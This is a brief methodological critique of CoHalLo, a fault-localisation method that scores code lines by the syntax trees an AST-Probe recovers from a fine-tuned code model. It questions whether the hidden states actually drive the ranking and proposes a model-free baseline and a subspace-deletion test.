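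CoHalLo takes for granted that the syntactic constructs the AST-Probe recovers from a code model are those that influenced the model's prediction. It fine-tunes the model to detect faulty programs, then uses the probe to rebuild a tree from the hidden states. A correctly rebuilt construct adds one point to each of its tokens, or 1.5 points if it is a loop, a condition or similar. CoHalLo ranks the lines with the most points as the most suspicious. With GraphCodeBERT, the top-ranked line contained an error in 42.5 per cent of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 83.3 per cent.

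This ranking could work even if the hidden states contributed nothing. Tokens inside several nested constructs get points from each one, so long lines in deeply nested blocks tend to rank first, and errors may be more common there. The paper's conclusion attributes the method's success to discrepancies between the predicted and the real tree, but its algorithm gives points for matches. An obvious baseline would give the same points to every construct in the real tree, without using a model. Troshin and Chirkova also found that fine-tuning a model to classify programs lost more of the information their probes could read than fine-tuning it to generate text or code. This makes it less likely that CoHalLo's detector relies on a well-preserved tree. Deleting the probe's subspace from the detector and measuring its accuracy again would directly test whether it does.
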